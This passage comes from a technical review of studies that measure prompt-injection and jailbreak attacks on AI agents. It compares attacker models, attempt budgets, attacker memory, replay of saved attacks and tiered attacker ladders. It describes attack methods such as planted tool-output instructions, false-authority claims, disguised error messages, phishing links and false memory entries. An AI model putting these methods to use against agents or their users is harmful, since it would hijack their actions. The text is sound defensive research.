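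Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They treated a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. This assumption is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, people share tricks and reuse what they learn from one case in the next.

### A grid of 2026 models

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect prompt injection in 100 synthetic scenarios. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking tool's reply is meant to make the agent record a set of blood pressure readings. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool on its next turn with almost exactly the right values.

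Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker a harmless goal because they wanted to measure only whether the agent follows planted instructions. An agent might refuse to steal a password because it recognizes theft, even if it would have obeyed a planted instruction to do something harmless.

The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes an injection, sees its score and the defender's reaction, and tries again, up to 20 times. The agents can look up the best injections so far and leave notes for one another. Each team starts with a technique from a database of methods that had worked against an older Gemini model.

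The main measure is the attack resistance rate, ARR@150, which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first 150 attempts succeeds. It equals 100% minus ASR@150. The whole group of attackers shares those 150 attempts. The table shows each defender's ARR@150 when only the attacking model changed.

| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
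|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

None of the three Flash attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario, although they were model-driven and adaptive and had 150 attempts per scenario, far more than most tests allow. Zero successes in 100 independent cases would normally put the upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR) at about 3%. But when Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when it used its full budget of 320 attempts.

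The choice of attacker made less difference when the defender was very weak. All four attackers could easily hijack GLM-5.3. The attackers differed most against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, where Argon cut the survival rate by more than half.

These results also weaken the idea that capable models are hard to attack. Kurakin and colleagues describe Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as strong on standard benchmarks, yet each resisted fewer than one attack in ten. These three are much less robust than their capability suggests, whereas the early Llama models were more robust. Training a model against injections probably matters more for robustness than its benchmark scores do.

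For groups of agents, the most useful figures come from tests where attacker and defender are the same model, because an insider often runs on the same model as the other agents. If a developer upgraded a system through the four Gemini versions but always tested it with the oldest attacker, ARR@150 would go from 17% to 79%, 76% and then 100%. If the attacker were upgraded too, the last figure would be 87%. The same problem arose when the systems that Huang and colleagues tested were upgraded. But the Gemini tests used planted text and one defending agent, so they don't show how large the effect would be with an insider.

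The absolute figures depend heavily on the test. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the external filters that normally surround Gemini, and their synthetic scenarios all have the same structure. In a separate test with the filters on and about 25 attempts per scenario, GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 *AgentDojo* scenarios. In the synthetic scenarios, with no filters and 150 attempts, the same attacker and target had an ASR of about 89%.

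### Hacking skill and persuasion

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are stronger injection attackers also tend to be more skilled in other areas of cybersecurity. They compared how well five models performed as attackers with the models' scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting software vulnerabilities.

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | ARR@150 of Gemini 3.6 Flash | ARR@150 of Gemini 4 Argon |
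|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 17.0% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7% | 15.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 9.0% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 3.0% | 87.0% |

With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the defender, the attackers rank in almost the same order as on ExploitBench. With Argon as the defender, the first four attackers are within about three points of each other, so the pattern depends almost entirely on Argon as the attacker. GLM-5.3 scores much higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench but did no better against either defender.

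Small differences in this table are not very reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks Gemini 3.6 Flash in both tables, apparently with the same setup, but its ARR@150 is 11% in the larger grid and 17% here. One pass through 100 scenarios also could not produce the figure of 99.1%, so the two tables must be based on different numbers of runs or cases.

Even a perfect match between the rankings wouldn't show that hacking skill was the cause. Argon is also the most capable Gemini model in general, and five attackers are too few to separate the effects of different skills. Panfilov and colleagues found a different pattern in chat jailbreaks, where success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. They suggest that persuasion may explain this, but warn that the correlation doesn't prove it.

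Argon's attacks seem to reflect skill at persuasion and organization at least as much as skill at hacking. Its agents checked the shared list of best injections more often and moved to promising approaches sooner. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task and at choosing words that didn't arouse suspicion. Testing an attacking model on a few known targets is probably a better way to measure its strength than relying on its score in another field.

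### When a stronger model is not a stronger attacker

The simplest reason a capable model attacks badly is that it refuses, and *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example. The paper's software converts ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt-injection tests. It runs the agent on a task, finds text an outsider could control, and sets a malicious goal. An attacking model then writes an injection and revises it for up to 12 rounds.

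The software also checks that the goal goes beyond what the outsider is entitled to decide. A shop can raise its own price without attacking anyone, but using a product name to redirect the customer's delivery is an attack because the customer decides where the order goes.

Wang and colleagues compared attacking models on AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 each succeeded in at least 50% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in only 29%, because it refused to write injections. As targets, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 were among the more robust models, but attacks on each still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

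The 29% thus reflects both the attacker's skill and its willingness to attack. A model that refused 40% of requests and succeeded in half of the rest would score 30%, even though it was no less skilled than a willing model that scored 50%. Testers should report refusals separately from failed attacks. A single ASR also doesn't show which cases the attacker refused. If it refused the most harmful goals, the system would look safest where misjudging its safety would do the most damage.

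Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned every attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed most of its tendency to refuse. They then remeasured each attacker's MMLU-Pro score so that the comparison used the altered model's capability. A criminal can fine-tune any model with public weights in the same way. Where that is possible, a test with an attacker that tends to refuse covers a weaker threat than the one the system faces. Kurakin and colleagues ran their Gemini attackers without safety classifiers and gave them harmless goals, and both choices probably reduced refusals. An outside tester using the public version of the same model might get a weaker attacker.

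Wang and colleagues compared the attackers in a single run without any defenses, and their AppWorld set contains 51 attacks. The gap between 29% and 50% therefore amounts to about 11 attacks, which is large enough to take seriously. However, the order of the three best attackers could easily change in another run.

Kimi K3's ranking also differed between tests. It was one of the more robust targets in AppWorld but one of the weakest in Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. AppWorld's malicious goals may have made it more likely to refuse, and attackers had 12 rounds there, compared with 150 attempts in the other scenarios. Neither paper separates the effects of these two differences.

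A newer model may be no better at attacking even when it doesn't refuse. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were equally strong attackers in the grid, each with an average ARR@150 of 42.1% across the seven defenders, although the newer version survived far more scenarios as a defender. A stronger model can also look no better because the target is too hard or too easy for the difference to show. For example, all three Flash attackers failed against Argon.

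### Knowledge of earlier attacks and of the target's reasoning

Changing what the attacker knows can matter as much as changing its model. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by varying the attacker's database of techniques. The table shows ARR@150 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender. In the last column, the database starts empty and gains a technique whenever an attack succeeds with one it doesn't already contain.

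| Attacker | No techniques supplied | Prepared database, fixed | Empty database, growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The prepared database helped the weaker attacker by 18 points and Argon by one point, apparently because Argon could find comparable techniques by itself within 150 attempts. A tester with a modest attacking model can therefore easily make up part of the difference by using a good collection of known techniques.

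The growing database had a much larger effect on Argon. The defender survived 34% of scenarios in the main results but only 5% when Argon could reuse what had just worked. A tester who resets the attacker after every case would greatly overestimate robustness to an attacker who remembers what worked. Panfilov and colleagues' forecast for human attackers leaves out this kind of learning.

The 5% figure may exaggerate how well techniques carry over in practice. All the scenarios share one design, so a technique that works in one may suit the others unusually well. The cases are also no longer independent, because later scenarios benefit from discoveries in earlier ones, so an attacker does better if it finds a good technique early.

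In another comparison, the attacker could read the defender's private reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, this access alone lowered ARR@150 by two points against each of the two oldest Gemini models, from 73% to 61% against another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 100% to 92% against Argon.

An insider in a debate reads the other agents' published arguments, but usually not their private reasoning. It has more information than an attacker who plants text on a web page and sees only whether the attack worked. Tests that hide the agents' reasoning from the attacker may therefore underestimate such an insider, though nobody has measured by how much. More information doesn't always help an attacker, as Ma and colleagues found with PIGuard's scores.

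### Knowledge of which model answers

Many systems contain agents that run on different models, and an outsider may not know which model will read the planted text. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined this using records of earlier runs in which five models received a tool result containing a planted instruction. The attackers in the study choose among six published templates and write no text of their own, so they are scripted attackers that differ in how they select the script.

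The fixed attacker uses the same template every time. The generic attacker uses the results from half of the runs to pick one template for all five models, and is scored on the other half. The targeted attacker does the same but can pick a different template for each model.

| Attacker | Average ASR | Runs in which the model flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| Generic | 70.2% | 6.3% |
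| Targeted | 80.6% | 2.3% |

The generic attacker did no better than the fixed attacker, which already used the template with the highest success in the records. Choosing a single template for all the models could therefore add little. A comparison with an average template might have shown a benefit.

Bhatti and Vaddina found that the targeted attacker's gain of 10.35 points may not reflect the value of knowing the model, because different templates had run under different settings and in unequal numbers. If one template ran mostly in settings where every attack did well, switching to it would raise the average even if the template were no better.

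They therefore repeated the comparison on more closely matched runs:

| Runs compared | Gain from knowing the model |
|---|---|
| All held-out runs | 10.35 points |
| Runs with the same rerun number | 3.75 points |
| Runs with the same rerun number and sandbox mode | 1.31 points |

Bhatti and Vaddina warn that the 1.31-point gain is not "a corrected effect" either. The rerun numbers are only labels, so pairing runs by number is arbitrary. When they matched runs by their actual configuration, the gain depended on how much weight each setting received. In a resampling test of the 1.31-point comparison, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.59 points to a gain of 8.24. These records don't establish that knowing the model raised the success rate.

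The unmatched gain also varied widely across models. ASR rose from 53.9% to 95.7% on GPT-5.4 mini, which accounts for about four fifths of the average gain. It rose by about 12 points on GPT-5.4, fell slightly on GPT-4o and stayed the same on the other two models.

There is better evidence that knowing the model helped the attacker avoid notice. The share of flagged runs fell by about four percentage points under every weighting, and the whole drop came from GPT-5.4. In matched runs, GPT-5.4 flagged the injection 22.6% of the time with the fixed template and 3.0% with the targeted one. The same judge model recorded both these flags and whether the attack worked, so Bhatti and Vaddina checked the result with a fixed list of words and found a similar drop.

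Avoiding a flag doesn't always lead to more harm in a system with several models. Bhatti and Vaddina used the same records to calculate what would happen if a second model took over whenever the first one failed to flag anything. With all five models available, the targeted attacker reduced the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because it had switched to templates that worked on the first model but failed against a possible replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without that model, the attacker increased estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. Nobody ran this system, and the calculation assumes that the first model raises its flag before it does any damage. Still, the result is a reason to measure attacks on the complete system, since an attacker chosen for its success against one agent may do poorly against the agent that takes over.

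## Experiments that vary attempts, memory and replay

An attacker's score also depends on how many attempts it gets, what it remembers between them, and whether the tester runs it live or replays its old messages. Jain and colleagues varied all three in one test environment, which makes their study the best source on these effects. However, they tested single models, so the results apply only indirectly to multi-agent systems.

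### Inside a battle

Each of the study's 21 scenarios gives the defending model a role, a task and text that the attacker controls. Eleven scenarios test planted instructions, six test leaks of private data, and the other four cover insecure output, a software supply chain and the extraction of a hidden prompt. In one scenario, the defender is a meta-reviewer for a conference and should reject a paper whose review scores fall below a threshold. The attacker writes the rebuttal and wins if the defender accepts the paper. In one battle, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the paper in round 12, after the attacker had added false "corrected" scores to the rebuttal.

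A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends early if the attacker wins. Before each new attempt, the attacker reads its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and feedback from the success check. The defender starts a fresh session every round and sees only its task and the current input.

A program then checks the defender's output, but no tools run. In the home-automation scenario, for example, the attacker wins if the defender lists an unlock command among its executed actions. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 644 test cases in 28 environments where agents do call tools and change the simulated surroundings. Its attacks can split a malicious task into several tool calls that each look harmless, which a test of single outputs can't represent.

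The main experiment, described earlier, consists of 945 battles in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked each other and themselves.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Jain and colleagues calculated ASR for smaller budgets by scoring the same battles at earlier rounds. The attackers, targets and texts are therefore identical in every row of this table.

| Rounds counted | Opus defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini defends | All battles |
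|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have found no weakness in Opus or GPT-5.4, the two strongest defenders. After 15 rounds, the attackers had won 108 battles, 23 of them in the last five rounds, so the total was still rising. GPT-5.4 looks slightly more robust than Opus after ten rounds and slightly less robust after 15, although neither difference is large enough to be reliable.

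The attackers' later messages must have been better than their opening ones to produce this curve. The attackers won 3 battles in the first round and 32 in the next two. If each round had only given them another independent try at the same odds, the first round would have produced at least as many wins as any later one, because the easiest battles would have ended first.

Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scenarios. Jain and colleagues revised candidate scenarios until successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, so they tended to remove tasks on which a single message was enough. The near-zero rate after one round is therefore not a fair estimate of how often single attempts succeed in general. The battles averaged about 14 rounds because most attacks failed, and each battle took between six and seven minutes.

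### What the attacker remembers

The control mentioned earlier, which compares attackers with and without attack history, directly tests whether they learn. With Opus and GPT-5.4 on both sides, attackers won 13 of 36 battles with the history and none without it.

Both conditions allowed up to 15 attempts, and a language model wrote new text for each one. The gap therefore comes from the information the attacker carried from one round to the next. This is the study's best evidence that adaptation matters separately from having a model write the attack.

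The main experiment supports the same conclusion. An attacker without history makes 15 opening moves in a row, and no opening move beat Opus or GPT-5.4 in the 630 battles where they defended. The control added 540 such attempts, and none succeeded.

Memory helped one attacker much more than the other. With access to their history, Opus won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. A tester who gave memory only to GPT-5.4 might have concluded that it hardly matters. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

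The control doesn't show which part of the history helped. The attacker may have learned how the defender reasons, or it may only have avoided sending nearly the same message 15 times. Testing an attacker that could see its own messages but not the replies would separate these effects. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), which studies jailbreaks over several turns, suggests that attackers without memory tend to repeat similar prompts. In its tests, a small attacking model with a compact record of the conversation did better than larger models without one.

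When the target refuses, that attacker also deletes the exchange and tries again, so the target never sees its own refusal. About half of the attacker's queries are such retries. This works because API users send the conversation history with each request and can edit it. An insider in a debate can't delete a failed argument, since the other agents have already read it. Success rates for attackers that delete refusals may therefore overstate what an insider could do. *Reject, Remember, Retry* recommends that reports state the number of queries, the backtracking rule and the judge.

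### The program around the model

A competition run by Jain and colleagues shows how much attackers' success can vary even when they use the same model. Participants wrote attacking and defending harnesses, the programs that build a model's prompts, store its state and read its output. All the harnesses ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and each battle had at most ten rounds. Across 17,584 scored battles, the average ASR of the attacking harnesses differed by up to 23 percentage points. A report that names only the attacking model and the number of rounds therefore omits the harness, which can matter as much as either.

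Attack success rates against the defending harnesses ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%, a spread of 26.5 points. These figures leave out 838 battles in which the defender's program crashed or timed out. The competition's original results counted some of those failures as wins for the attacker, so they partly measured whether a participant's software worked, and their spread was 44.7 points.

A simple prompt change can also help a defender against some attacks but not others. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main text of its task over later additions that contradict it. With Opus attacking, ASR across six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 45 to none in the meta-reviewer scenario, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the scenario with a secret from an earlier user's session, since that attack doesn't depend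 on a false addition.

The ASR of zero is less certain than it would seem from 45 battles, because all 13 earlier wins came from the 15 battles against Gemini. Winning none of those 15 is still consistent with an ASR against Gemini of up to about 18%. The attacker could adapt to the defender's replies but didn't know about the new paragraph, so an attacker that knew about it might do better.

### What the defender remembers

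In another control, Opus attacked all three models in three scenarios. Jain and colleagues varied whether the defender kept the conversation from earlier rounds, and whether the attacker's instructions assumed that it did. Each figure in the table is the ASR over 54 battles.

| What the attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 57.4% | 31.5% |
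| One continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

In the first row, giving the defender a memory lowered ASR by 26 points. Almost all of the reduction came from one scenario, in which the defender extracted action items from meeting notes and the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 when the defender had to protect an earlier user's secret, and stayed at 5 when it acted as a meta-reviewer. A defender that has already questioned an account number in the notes may recognize it when it reappears in new wording, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Because the results differed so much across the three scenarios, the 26-point average is a poor guide to other tasks.

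The attacker did worse with instructions written for one continuing conversation, even when they described the situation correctly. Against a defender with memory, it won 14.8% of battles with those instructions and 31.5% with instructions that described the situation incorrectly. A real attacker could use either set, so the defender's measured robustness is at most 68.5%, not 85.2%.

Agents in a group differ in how much earlier context they keep. Debaters usually see the whole discussion, while a coordinator may start a new worker for every task. Memory can also help an attacker. Jiang and colleagues test one type of attack that plants a false user preference in an agent's long-term memory, which later leads the agent to accept a request it would normally refuse. Jain and colleagues gave their defenders only the current conversation, so their results don't measure this risk.

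### Replaying saved attacks

In the frozen replay, Jain and colleagues sent each of their 62 saved input sequences three times to each of the three models. Each sequence includes the failed inputs before the successful one, and every input went to a fresh session. The table shows how often a replay succeeded.

| Model the attack originally beat | Replayed on Opus | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini |
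|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (12 sequences) | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini (38 sequences) | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

When replayed on the model they had originally succeeded against, the sequences worked in 67.2% of trials. The same text failed in the other trials because models sample their answers, so their responses vary. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed a problem.

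On other models, the sequences succeeded in only 11.8% of trials, though the rate varied widely by original and new target. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini about as well as attacks that had beaten Gemini itself, but attacks that had beaten Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. The average is low partly because more than half of the sequences came from battles against Gemini. Giving each original target equal weight raises it to about 17.5%.

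A developer who tested Opus with the 50 attack sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 or Gemini would measure an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.7%. Live attackers won 7.9% of all battles against Opus, and that total includes battles in scenarios where no attacker ever succeeded. Attack text written for one model can therefore be a poor test of another, even when a capable attacker wrote it.

### Replay against a team of agents

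Replay tests of whole groups have the same problem. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant with five agents, including a senior operator with final authority and a safety advisor. An outside attacker sends messages while posing as, for example, a regulator, manager or supplier. The attacker has up to ten turns to make the simulated plant lose one of six critical safety functions, such as core cooling. The simulator determines whether this has happened from the state of the plant, without a judge model.

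Lee and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the attacks. They replayed 149 recorded sessions against four teams, each running on a single model. They also ran 574 tests on each of two of these teams, in which the attacker wrote new messages.

| Model behind all five agents | Replayed attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | – |
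| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | – |

Under replay, GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku differed by only four lost sessions, which could easily be due to chance. Haiku was clearly much more vulnerable to new attacks. A developer choosing between the two models using replay alone might have picked the weaker one.

Replay didn't cause the whole gap, because the sessions also differed. Lee and colleagues kept only recordings with at least three attacker turns and a clear diagnostic score. A session ends as soon as the attacker wins, and almost all wins came within the first three turns, so this rule probably removed many of the fastest successful attacks. Replaying an unfiltered sample would have given a fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues state that their replay doesn't estimate how vulnerable each team would be to an attacker that adapts to it, and that the recorded attacks may be better suited to the weaknesses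 of the team they were first written against.

They also make a stronger claim, that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses. Their evidence is that 50 of the 149 sessions defeated at least one team and none defeated all four. Chance alone would produce nearly the same result. If each team had lost sessions at random at its own rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one team, and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. Each team played each session only once. Replaying the sessions on the same team would show how many of its failures are repeatable.

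The filtering also hid the effect of adding a safety advisor, which differed between the two teams. With the plant in its normal state and all guardrails on, adding the advisor to the GPT-5.4 mini team cut the ASR of new attacks from 20.8% to 1.4%. In the Haiku team, the same addition raised it from 33.3% to 43.1%. The logs show that Haiku's advisor approved many requests from false authorities that GPT-5.4 mini's advisor vetoed. No recording from this configuration survived the filter, so the replay couldn't have shown the effect. Each figure comes from 72 sessions with a single random seed, so the increase for Haiku may be partly due to chance.

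### Equal numbers of attempts

Comparisons between live attackers need equal budgets. In Jain and colleagues' study, the three pooled attackers together had three times as many battles as any one of them. Against GPT-5.4, the pool found 30 successful inputs and Opus alone found 16. At the same rate, Opus would have found about 48 in three times as many battles, so the pool found fewer successes per battle than Opus did.

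Using several attacker models is a better way to find different weaknesses than running one model for longer. In a follow-up with 20 battles per pairing, Gemini's meta-reviewer lost 15 battles to another copy of Gemini, 11 to Opus and none to GPT-5.4. More attempts with GPT-5.4 might never have exposed that weakness.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods by target calls, the number of replies each method obtains from the target. The paper uses this unit because every method needs target calls and testers can count them even when the target is a closed model. Providers also limit requests and may suspend accounts that send many harmful ones, so target calls are often the attacker's scarcest resource.

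On Llama 3.1 8B, which attacker was stronger depended on the number of calls. After five calls, the model-driven method TAP had an ASR of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. This report counts Best-of-N as a scripted attacker because it randomly changes characters in a request by a fixed procedure. Its 4.5-point lead may not be real, because a model judged the replies and the chance of wrongly counting a failed attack as a success grows with the number of attempts.

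A set of eight fixed templates also did well, with an average attack success rate of 90.7% on five models. That was higher than six of the seven model-driven methods achieved with up to 100 calls. The comparison favored the templates, because the model-driven methods used Qwen2.5 7B, a small and older model, to write their attacks. In a second test on newer targets with 20 calls, the same templates succeeded on 33% of requests against GPT-5 and 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP, still using Qwen2.5 7B, succeeded on 50% and 43%.

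Counting only target calls leaves out the work of the attacking model. ReNeLLM needed a single target call to reach an ASR of 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, but it called its attacking model 17.5 times on average. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls for the same ASR. He, Wen and colleagues report the two counts separately because someone worried about a blocked account would prefer ReNeLLM, while someone with little computing power would prefer PAIR.

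### Equal amounts of computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead combine all the work of an attack into one number, the floating-point operations it requires. They follow an old practice in security of describing a system's strength by the effort needed to break it. For a model with N parameters that processes L tokens:

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

A target with 4 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens uses about 2 trillion operations, or 2 TFLOPs. The total also includes the operations used by the attacking model, the judge and any gradient calculations. Counting operations matters most for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which tries 128 candidate strings in every step, because such a step counts the same as sending one template in the paper's query budget.

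Which of two attacks ranks as stronger can depend on whether the budget is measured in queries or computation. On Qwen3 4B, PAIR had an ASR of 98% after ten queries, compared with 86% for a set of templates. But PAIR needed 31.3 TFLOPs to reach an ASR of 50%, while the templates needed 21.2.

These totals can't include the judge in the way the paper describes. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens each time, so by the formula a single judgment takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than the reported total for either attack. Adding 32 TFLOPs to every step would make PAIR's extra computation proportionally smaller and could change which attack uses more. For closed models, computation is a rough estimate at best, because outsiders don't know their size.

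For groups of agents, testers would have to decide what counts as a target call. In the debates run by Ju and colleagues, one attack involves at least nine answers from the benign agents. In the control room, a single message can set off an exchange among five agents. Counting model replies would make an attack on a large group seem to require a lot of effort even if the attacker sent only one message. The number of messages the attacker sends and the number of complete runs it gets better reflect a real attacker's limits, and testers can report total computation separately.

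A trained insider has most of its contact with the group before the test. The one trained by Ju and colleagues could be built with about 6,000 debates, which a count of attempts per test case would leave out. Spread over the 1,200 debates in the test, they add five training debates to each. An attacker who wanted to influence a single decision would still need all 6,000, while one who planned to attack the same kind of group every day could spread them over so many attacks that they would add almost nothing to each.

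## Tests built from attackers of rising strength

A tiered test runs a series of attackers against the same system and reports a separate score for each. If neighboring tiers differ in only one respect, which is rare in published tests, the change in score shows how much that difference matters.

### AutoPI's ladder

Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers on an "attacker-strength ladder". The lowest rung is *AgentDojo*'s fixed template, which is also the starting point, or seed, for their own attacker, AutoPI. In one case, a user asks an agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The attacker controls text on the article's page and wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link.

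AutoPI tries the seed first. If the seed fails, a language model goes through a catalog of 132 ways to construct an injection and writes one short line for each. In the example, a line disguised as an error message worked on the seventh attempt. If every line fails, AutoPI reworks them. A judge model reads each failed attempt and gives a reason, for instance that the agent treated the text as data and ignored it. The attacking model then writes up to three new versions of the line, using the same type of construction. This gives at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per case. AutoPI can also skip the catalog and rewrite the seed up to 600 times.

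The other attackers are AutoDojo, described earlier, and two that prepare before the test. PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (2026), keeps a library of attack strategies, with a template, examples and known failure conditions for each. A router picks the strategies that suit the case and the target model, an attacking agent tries and revises injections, and a digester updates the library with what worked and what failed. Damianakis and Psounis had PIMiner build its library on *AgentDojo* against the same model they later tested, then froze the library. Climbing the Hill (CtH) is a small model trained by reinforcement learning against three increasingly robust targets.

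Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker roughly the computation that AutoPI's full run had used, including any training. Equal numbers of attempts would have made a poor comparison, because PIMiner's attacking agent writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. One attempt takes it about 14 GPU-seconds, compared with 0.6 for AutoPI. The table shows the results with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoDojo doesn't support the workspace suite, so one column leaves that suite out.

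| Attacker | Attempts per case | ASR, all four suites | ASR, three suites | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | 1 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 |
| AutoPI, seed and sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26 |
| AutoPI, seed, sweep and rework | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| AutoPI, seed and its rewrites | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 |
| AutoDojo | 104 | – | 62.2% | 21 |
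| CtH | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |

Some budgets weren't quite equal. AutoDojo used about three times its share, and the two shorter versions of AutoPI used less than theirs.

The first three rows are nested. The sweep includes the seed, and the full version includes both, so apart from chance each must do at least as well as the row above. Their ASR rises from 10.4% to 24.4% and then 42.9%, but the number of attempts also rises, so the gains could come from better methods or from more attempts. With attempts held at 529, rewriting the seed broke 67.0% of cases, and the full version broke 42.9%. *AgentDojo*'s template was evidently close to wording that works on this model, so staying near it worked better.

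CtH broke 42.6% of the cases on its first attempt and PIMiner broke 31.9%, which shows how much they gained from preparation. In a separate limit test that gave the prepared attackers 100 attempts, more than equal cost allowed, CtH rose to 87.4% and PIMiner to 65.4%, still slightly below AutoPI's seed rewriting. CtH's equal-cost score also depends on an estimate of 78 GPU-hours for its training, which Damianakis and Psounis call a lower bound.

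Familiarity with the benchmark may explain part of the trained attackers' lead. On IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from a public attack competition, PIMiner broke 16, CtH 15 and AutoPI's full version 14. The released PIMiner library had already been exposed to 20 of those scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI broke 10, PIMiner 9 and CtH 8. These differences are too small to rank the three attackers, but CtH clearly didn't repeat its large lead on AgentDojo.

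Testing with attackers of rising strength is less useful against a robust target. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI achieved 20% to 50% higher ASR than the other adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5. In absolute terms, it broke 6 of 97 cases, while CtH and PIMiner broke 5 each. Among the 57 cases AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke 6 and AutoDojo broke 4. The fixed seed alone broke 4 of the 97, so this test barely distinguishes the attackers.

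### Success rate and technique coverage

The last column of the table gives technique coverage, the number of techniques with at least one successful injection. AutoPI's full version covered the most, with 31 techniques, although CtH broke about twice as many cases. Even the sweep alone covered more techniques than CtH, though it had only 230 successes and CtH had up to 788. More than 99% of CtH's successful injections claimed some kind of authority.

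Coverage matters because a developer may fix only the weaknesses that a test reveals. If every successful attack in a test relies on false authority, training the agent to check authority claims could greatly lower ASR while leaving the agent just as vulnerable to text in another language. AutoPI broke one travel case with an instruction entirely in French, a technique that none of the other attackers used successfully.

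AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because the list of techniques that guides its sweep also defines coverage. To reduce this bias, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every successful text without knowing which attacker wrote it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. On a measure of text variety that doesn't use the list, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI, depending on the language model used to compare the texts. AutoPI's lead over CtH in variety is therefore more convincing than its lead over PIMiner.

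AutoPI stops at its first success in each case, so it tries techniques late in the sweep less often. A technique missing from the recorded successes is therefore not evidence that the target resists it. Reports should list how often the attacker tried each technique as well as how often it worked.

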